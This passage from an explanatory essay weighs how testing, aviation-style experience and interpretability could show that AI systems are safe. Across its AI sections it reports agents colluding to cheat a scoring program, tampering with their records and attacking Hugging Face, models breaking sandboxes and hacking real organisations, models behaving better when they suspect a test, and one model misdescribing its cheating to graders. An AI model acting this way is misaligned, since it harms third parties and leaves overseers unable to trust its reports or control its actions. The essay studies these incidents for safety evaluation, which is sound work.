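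Downer agrees about most products, but he argues that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to be almost certain, so doubts that an engineer could sensibly ignore elsewhere become important. A wing theory that is 5 per cent out is still useful because the designer can make the wing a little bigger, but nobody knows what margin to add for a cause of failure that no one has imagined. Downer and Constant disagree less than it seems, because Downer's account of how airliners became safe borrows Constant's idea of "recursive practice", in which engineers learn from each failure and improve the next design.

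Some safety experts argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators should stop asking for numbers and insist on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and because there is surprisingly little evidence about how much good practice improves safety. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and on what people know about it.

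They suggest one way past the limit. Evidence that a program is simple and that its developers have proved things about it may justify some confidence that it contains no faults at all, even though it doesn't establish any particular failure rate. If engineers have good grounds to be 90 per cent sure of that, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the program will never fail, however long it runs. Someone who knew only that it had run for 1,000 hours without failing would put the chance of another billion such hours at one in a million. A 10 per cent doubt is still far too much for a flight control system, but engineers could get this kind of confidence only by understanding the program, since no practicable amount of testing would provide it.

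### What theory adds after a crash

The repairs that Decker describes depend on many small theories, though they need no grand one. The changes to the Comet after the first loss were made before anyone knew the cause, and they failed. Once investigators knew that the cause was fatigue at the corners of openings, they could tell which changes would help and warn the makers of other pressurised aircraft, none of which had yet broken up in that way.

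The investigators needed theory to design the test that found the cause. Because the damage depended on how many times the cabin was pressurized, and hardly at all on how long it stayed pressurized, they could simulate years of flights in a few weeks in the tank. Butler and Finelli's very long test times assume that testers have no such shortcut. They calculate that a system receiving only one input a month could be tested to the required level in 16 days, if each input took a tenth of a second to try. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened nearly as much.

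Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow, does similar work for accidents like Aloha 243. The intensity of the stress at the tip of a crack in a wide sheet is roughly

*K* = σ√(π*a*)

where σ is the stress in the sheet and *a* is half the length of the crack. If forty cracks, each a centimetre long, join into one of 40 centimetres, *K* rises by a factor of √40, or 6.3. In aluminium, the growth of a crack on each flight increases with roughly the cube of *K*, so the long crack grows about 250 times as fast as each of the short ones did. That explains why inspectors who expected slow growth had so little time. It also told engineers to look for lines of small cracks in every ageing airliner with similar joints, whoever had built it.

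The cube rule is only an empirical regularity, which engineers measure for each alloy. They use it to work out how often to inspect an aircraft, so that a crack too small to see at one inspection can't become dangerous before the next. They didn't foresee the Aloha 243 accident because they had applied the theory to the wrong arrangement of cracks. Afterward they had to correct their assumption about the cracks, but they could keep the theory.

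An explanation of a failure also shows which aircraft need the fix. Volcanic ash melts in the hottest part of a jet engine, sticks to the parts behind it and blocks the flow of air. This can happen to new and old engines, on twin-engined aircraft as well as 747s, so forecasters now track ash clouds and airlines route all their jets around them. With only a table of engine failures, the industry would have known that a 747 once lost all four engines at night near Java, but would have had to guess whether the cause was the aircraft, the route, the fuel or the weather.

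## What can testing and experience show about the safety of an AI system?

Driverless cars are the best evidence that people can show an AI system to be safe without a theory of how it works. The cars rely heavily on neural networks. Anyone can count how often the cars crash, even though nobody can work this out in advance from the networks' weights.

### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how long it would take to show by test driving that autonomous cars are safe. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Setting 3/*T* equal to this rate, under the rule used above for aircraft, gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about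 twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That would show only that self-driving cars were probably no worse than human drivers. If the cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths, testers would have to drive them about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the public used the cars, that they were safe.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has covered almost exactly the RAND distance. It reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes causing serious injuries, the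 reduction is 95 per cent, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

The match with RAND's figure is a coincidence. RAND's calculation is about deaths and assumes that none occur, whereas Waymo's strongest evidence is about injuries, which are much more common and so take far fewer miles to measure. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found a similar one. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher, though it had only recently started there and the figure is probably based on few miles.

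The record also covers a limited range of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo has compared its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, which excludes freeways. These limits don't contradict the 82 per cent figure, but they raise the problem of relevance again, since we can learn little about freeways or unmapped roads from a good record on mapped city streets.

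Even so, this is impressive evidence, and it owes a lot to the nature of the job. A whole fleet of nearly identical cars does the same thing every day, so experience with one car applies to the rest. A bad crash may kill several people, but it leaves everyone else free to stop the fleet and fix the fault. And human drivers provide a known rate to beat. (Waymo updates its software too, so even these miles don't all belong to quite the same driver.)

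### How many clean runs?

*Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, are easier to test many times than cars and aircraft, because a developer can run ten thousand copies of a model at once and a failed test usually wrecks nothing. The same 3/*T* rule gives the number of failure-free test runs a developer would need to support a stated failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. The last two columns of this table are illustrations that assume each run takes an hour and people later give the model 10 million tasks a day.

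| Failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time with 10,000 copies | Failures in use at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12.5 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 34 years | 1 every 100 days |

For a small failure, such as a badly formatted spreadsheet, an afternoon of testing is enough. A developer with enough money could run enough tests to support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million. But ten failures a day is far too many if each one is a break-in at another company, and one every hundred days is too many if each could kill a large number of people.

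These numbers are also best cases. They depend on four assumptions, all of them questionable for frontier models: that the tested model is the one people will use, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, that each run is independent of the others, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### A new model every ten weeks

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026. The card for Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Each of the first three was Anthropic's newest Mythos model for 72 days on average. A model completing 10 million tasks a day would finish 720 million before a different model replaced it. If every task went perfectly,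 that record would support a failure rate of at most about one in 240 million.

Outside testing doesn't always keep up either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many new models before their release. But *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that, for the first time, Anthropic released a model without sending it to the institute.

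Airlines face a mild version of this problem and handle it by relying on stable designs. Successive versions of an AI system may sometimes be similar too, but a small step in the version number does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards against misuse. The test task offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs, and in 53 per cent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 per cent to 7 per cent.

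The experiment was quick, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if a tester had found in September that telling the model about the test made almost no difference, and had assumed the same of the next version, that assumption would have been badly wrong two months later.

### What counts as a mile?

A mile is a reasonable unit for measuring a car's safety, because every mile gives the car some chance to crash. But people use language models for poems, tax questions and running other software, and most of those tasks give the model no chance to do serious harm. Counting all of them in its safety record makes a model look safer than the evidence supports.

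Suppose one task in 100,000 gives a model a real opportunity to do something disastrous. A test of a million tasks would include about ten such opportunities. A model with a one in four chance of taking each opportunity would still have a better than one in twenty chance of passing all ten, so a million tasks without a disaster can't rule out such a model.

The measured rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, as Anthropic's search for past incidents illustrates. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases.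 The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that this search missed, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which no such incident could have happened. Neither figure is *the* failure rate of Claude. The wider search was still worthwhile, and no airline could review its past flights so thoroughly. Its results are good evidence that these incidents were rare in the records searched, but they don't show how often a model would do the same thing in circumstances that seldom appear in those records.

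### Failing together

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran a very large number of *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task without step-by-step instructions. Each agent had its own problem and was supposed to work alone. Some problems were impossible because the test contained mistakes.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that studies the risks of AI agents, concentrates on the week from 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every problem. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the results, and even tried to tamper with the records of their own work. While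 doing so, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

According to the account in Astral Codex Ten, more than 90 per cent of the agents that were in contact when the attack began joined in, knowing that it was outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely stopped them.

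If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one in a hundred chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and 700 joining would have been practically impossible. The agents were mostly copies of one model in nearly the same situation, and they were reading one another's messages, so whatever persuaded one was likely to persuade others. Airliners of the same type also share flaws, but a crack in one fuselage doesn't spread to the others. The 90 per cent figure should worry anyone who plans to have AI systems monitor one another, at least if the monitors are copies of the systems they monitor.

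Shared weights also make test results look stronger than they are. Suppose testers run 20 scenarios 500 times each and see no failures. If these were 10,000 separate trials, they would support a failure rate below about one in 3,300. But if the model does much the same thing each time in a given scenario, the testers have learned about only 20 situations. A model that failed in one in eight situations would have a 7 per cent chance of passing all 20. The testers would learn more from new scenarios than from further repeats.

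The incident had a precursor in June, when OpenAI noticed odd network traffic from agents that had found an earlier way to communicate. OpenAI blocked the traffic without working out what it was. Aviation became safe partly because investigators kept going until they found the cause of a failure, but nobody did that here until after the larger incident. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for a total of six days. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. AI companies therefore have plenty of experience, but very little of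 the investigation that made experience useful to airlines.

People disagree about how alarming the July incident was. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. But the agents were working toward a good score. They never discussed copying themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control, and they made little effort to hide from people.

### Models that suspect a test

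Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, a language model can often detect that it is being tested, because the situation is a little too neat or contains an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. An AI system shows *evaluation awareness* when it concludes, correctly or not, that it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which the model considered whether it might be undergoing an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. The Chinese technology outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技) gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

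A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. A model could consider the possibility without believing it, and then behave exactly as it would have anyway, which is what Anthropic asks its models to do.

There is some sign that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural tests, and a judging model scored how far any such awareness had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of transcripts the score was high enough to indicate an effect on a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether the affected choices were better or worse, or by how much.

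The two cheating rates that peralice measured for Fable 5.2 can be used to see how much this could matter. Suppose a model cheats on 7 per cent of tempting tasks when it thinks it is in a test and on 34 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, testers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 ≈ 8 per cent.

If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of similar tasks in ordinary use, the rate there will be

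0.10 × 7 + 0.90 × 34 ≈ 31 per cent.

The testers would be wrong by a factor of nearly four, and more testing wouldn't help, because a million further runs would only make the 8 per cent figure more precise. This problem differs from a shortage of miles or flying hours, which people can reduce by waiting.

A model told that a benchmark measures its behaviour may behave better without any plan to deceive. The statement may simply serve as a reminder that behaviour matters, much as a sign about shoplifting might for a customer. But the developer's score would still be wrong, because it wouldn't show how the model behaves without the reminder.

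Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21 per cent) the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it tried to get harmful code past a real software developer. With so few runs, the true rate of such actions could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent.

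Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This makes it hard to excuse the attacks on the grounds that the model thought it was only being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

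Their advice implies that bad behaviour in a test is worth taking seriously whatever the model believed, but that good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model believed it was being tested.

### What a falling rate establishes

People who trust iteration have a good reply to all this. Testing revealed the July incidents, which nobody had predicted from a theory, and testers and developers responded. AISI, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and newer models do better.

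Anthropic's sandbox results are the most striking example. A *sandbox* is a computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often models used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. That is a fall of more than nine tenths in five months. It would be a mistake to dismiss an improvement this large, which a wing designer would take seriously.

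A newer model's much lower score shows that something about the model changed and that it does much less of this particular thing in this particular kind of test, but not why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause might be improved training or greater awareness of the test, and either could produce a score of 3.1 per cent.

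A measured cheating rate also depends on the tasks. Across a set of tempting tasks, peralice measured a cheating rate of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. A difference that big is surely meaningful, so someone choosing between models can use the ranking, at least for similar work. But Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of those tasks, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs on the single task described earlier. A company therefore can't infer from either of Fable 5.2's rates how often the model will cheat there.

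Testers also have to detect cheating before they can count it. AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds because the program that looks for cheating may miss some. Suppose an old model cheats in 40 per cent of runs and testers catch 95 per cent of those cases, while a new model cheats in 10 per cent but so skilfully that they catch only 40 per cent. The measured rate falls from 38 per cent to 4 per cent, which looks like a more than ninefold improvement, but the real improvement is fourfold. Peralice nearly made this kind of mistake. Fable 5.2 described its solutions so convincingly that the cheating the graders had flagged looked like false alarms, until a closer look showed that the descriptions didn't match the code. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening,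 some faster than the team had expected.

Testers can partly address most of these problems. They can run the same task with and without hints that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. They can plant known examples of cheating to measure how many their monitors miss. They can also look at real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1 and found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. Anthropic says these were attempts to finish the user's task rather than to pursue some other goal. This is reassuring about ordinary work, but at 10 million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01 per cent would still mean nearly a thousand unwanted actions.

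However, real work can't supply the most important cases, those in which a model could seize control. Testers can only stage them, as in Soares's story of Bob the mock dictator, and staging them convincingly gets harder as models' knowledge of the world grows.

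## How could an understanding of a model's workings support a claim that it is safe?

If researchers knew why a model behaves well, they could work out whether it would still do so in situations too dangerous to test. They have nearly complete explanations of a few tiny networks and have proved some properties of small ones. Their tools for frontier models give only partial explanations, and are much better at finding problems than at showing that there are none.

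### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into narrower claims, until each rests on evidence that a critic can inspect. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years. They missed the risk of fuel reaching a very hot pipe.

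Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers. It claims that the agent will delete data without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 of the cases where it could. Two branches might support the claim:

| | Test results | Account of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 30,000 tests in which the agent could have deleted data, with no unauthorised deletion | An internal signal for "the customer has agreed"; when researchers switch it by hand, the agent deletes or refuses accordingly |
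| Argument | By the 3/*T* rule, the rate is below 1 in 10,000 in cases like these | The agent deletes only when the signal is on, so it will also refuse in cases unlike the tests |
| Assumptions | The tests resemble real work, the runs are independent, and the agent acts the same when it suspects a test | Nothing else can trigger a deletion, the signal tracks real permission in unfamiliar cases, and the company uses the same weights and tools that the researchers studied |

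The account of the mechanism applies to cases that nobody tested. Perhaps none of the 30,000 tests involved a full disk and an impatient customer. If the researchers are right about the mechanism, these conditions matter only if they change the signal, which the researchers can check directly. They can also check whether the signal depends on whether the agent classifies its situation as a test.

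A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent behaves well only because it suspects a test. Both that kind of agent and an honest one would pass all 30,000 tests, so the results leave the chance at 10 per cent. Suppose researchers also have a method that detects 80 per cent of such agents and never flags an honest one. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent.

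The hardest assumption to justify in the right-hand column is that nothing else can trigger a deletion. Researchers can show that a signal matters by switching it on or off, but to rule out other triggers they have to account for the rest of the network.

Understanding a model's mechanisms can also support a safety claim more modestly, by suggesting what to test. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this, but researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the failure easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport scanned for weapons with a system that had a similar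 weakness. The explanation supplied the idea for the label test, which anyone who thinks of it can run without looking inside the network.

### One network explained almost completely

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for mechanisms inside trained networks. Its best-known complete explanation dates from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7 because the count starts again after 113. The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums. It first memorised those and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right.

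The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a number *a*, it computes the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and it does the same for *b*. It then combines them as in the school formula

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and its partner for sines. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and a full turn brings the angle back to its starting point, so the sum wraps round at 113 automatically. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is largest when *c* is correct.

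With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, making them hard to tell apart. The network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the parts of the network's calculation that used these five values, and its performance collapsed. When they removed everything else, it did no worse.

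This is an explanatory theory of one network, since anyone can use it to work out how the network will handle a sum without running it. It is also a counterexample to part of the argument in Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, that a valid safety case needs a theory of the device as well as tests, and that no usable theory of a large neural network is possible because it would just be a catalogue of billions of weights. Worden compares such a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 answers right, we have learned only about those 120. The addition network also began as a catalogue of weights, and the researchers reduced it to a few lines of trigonometry. Worden may still be right about most of what a large model does, but a large number of weights doesn't by itself rule out a usable theory.

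An explanation of how one network works doesn't automatically apply to the next. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with slightly different designs could learn the same clock addition by different procedures. Testing only the networks' answers would hardly have revealed the difference.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, then used explanations of how the networks worked to prove lower limits on how often they were right. One way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every possible input, which needs no understanding but quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. The team found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. Their main obstacle was the part of the weights that fitted no pattern. The errors it caused were individually small, but a proof has to allow for them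 all adding up in the worst way, which weakened the guarantees.

### Finding hidden motives in large models

At each step, a language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate these into English. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. After training, the activations rebuilt from the descriptions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original activations.

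The team tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model wrote next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. This is the kind of intervention Woodward asks for, and it is better evidence than a plausible description alone.

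In a harder test, an auditing game, researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors had to find the motive without seeing the data that caused it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

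That is at least a fourfold improvement, but a clean audit would still add little to a safety case. Suppose the server company used an audit that had a 15 per cent chance of detecting a bad agent and never flagged a good one. If the audit found nothing, the company's estimate of the chance that its agent was bad would fall only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Twenty clean audits would bring it below half a per cent if their chances of success were independent, but audits of the same model with the same tool may well miss the same things. A company would also have to pick out the right answer from any wrong guesses, whereas the experimenters in the game already knew it.

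The tools have been more useful for correcting test results. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers suppressed an activation pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). They found the pattern by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and they understood very little else about how the model worked. It is hard to be sure that suppressing the pattern affected only test recognition, but the higher rate is still reason not to rely on the original result of zero.

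The translated activations also contained signs of suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of the real conversations that Anthropic checked.

### When the explanation is wrong

The translations sometimes contain false statements. One description of the rabbit couplet mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Readers can catch that error by looking at the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

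Older tools have a related problem, which is that rewording a sentence can change what they show. Researchers often train a second, simpler network to imitate part of a model, because its units are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same units stay active when a sentence is reworded. In their opening example, a sentence activates units that an auditor would label as being about cultivating a pathogen. Swapping in a synonym makes units about workplace culture the most active, and the auditor lets the request through. When another model reworded sentences for the small language model GPT-2, the original and reworded versions shared the equivalent of about two of their twenty most active units in the worst layer.

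Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed after 21 per cent of even the smallest rewordings. Current frontier models are probably much more stable. But an auditor who relies on the labels needs to know how much they can change, and developers usually check the imitation only on ordinary text.

Another common method is to look for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that does a particular job. Researchers score a candidate by keeping its connections, replacing the signals on all the others, and measuring how well this preserves the model's answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the standard score ranked higher the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new examples.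 They traced part of the error to the replaced signals, which put the remaining connections in conditions that never occur in the whole model. They then selected 100 pairs that the score persistently ranked the wrong way round. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

Evidence for a mechanism may not be relevant to the claim it is meant to support, just as a fatigue test may mislead if engineers over-pressurised the fuselage section beforehand. A safety case that cites a circuit in a model would therefore need to include evidence that the method for finding circuits works.

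### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger often reveals right away that the programmer was wrong about several things. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

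In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But they do this in small models specially trained to have few connections, so they have not yet explained an existing model this way. Gao writes that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

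Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on fully understanding models. Nanda and colleagues say they were disappointed by the progress of such attempts, including their own. One obstacle is *self-repair*. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts make up for it, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part was doing. The team now starts from a practical problem, such as stopping a model from acting differently in tests, tries the simplest method first, and judges methods by whether they solve the problem.

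Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that people need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In another part of the interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he can't see researchers ever understanding enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also made this shift. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved from its long-term programme of full understanding towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

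The best objection to full understanding comes from a commenter under Gao's essay, who points out that being certain of an answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it could make the answer wrong. That would take an account of the whole model, in more detail than a person could hold in mind. If researchers settle for a good approximate argument instead, the commenter can't see how their aim is more ambitious than DeepMind's.

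This objection matters most for the hardest safety claims, such as "the agent has no hidden motive" and "nothing else can trigger a deletion". Both are claims of absence, which partial tools can refute but not establish. Such tools can still be useful, because a developer who finds a hidden motive can delay the release.

Some people think the pessimists gave up too soon. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks are more orderly than they look. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one of his examples is a unit in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such units as evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata thinks this one detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford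 University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

### Could people understand it at all?

Both camps assume that the network contains something a person could understand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the assumption is that humans can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time and good explanations, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it.

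Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine two sets of concepts, those the model uses and those people have. People could learn some of the concepts that only the model has. Others might be *alien concepts*, which matter to the model's behaviour but which nobody could translate into human terms. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, researchers could not explain it however good their tools were. They do not argue that the assumption is true, but ask others to prove or refute it.

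A little evidence supports the weak form. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions that depended on those ideas. But the researchers had kept only ideas they had reason to think were teachable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives a more general reason for hope, which is that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. This is somewhat encouraging, but biologists still can't predict every harmful effect of a new drug, which is why regulators require clinical trials.

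Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that interpretability explains models rather than the whole systems that act. These systems may include tools, stored notes and other agents. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents persuaded one another by exchanging messages. A perfect account of one agent would have had to cover how it responds to such messages, and someone would still have had to work out what 1,200 agents would do together.

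### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in some range. A computer can check all the cases, so no one has to understand why the property holds.

The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. For a research prototype, engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that needed a few megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

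A unit in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit receives *x*, another receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output at most 1, so adding the two maximums shows only that the sum is at most 2. Checking positive and negative *x* separately proves the limit of 1, because in each case one of the units outputs zero.

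Each unit may double the number of cases, so 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids most of these cases by splitting a unit into two only when it has to. They used it to prove that 42 of the networks never rate "no turn" as the best option when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. They also proved several other properties and found an input that broke another, but the program ran out of time on some.

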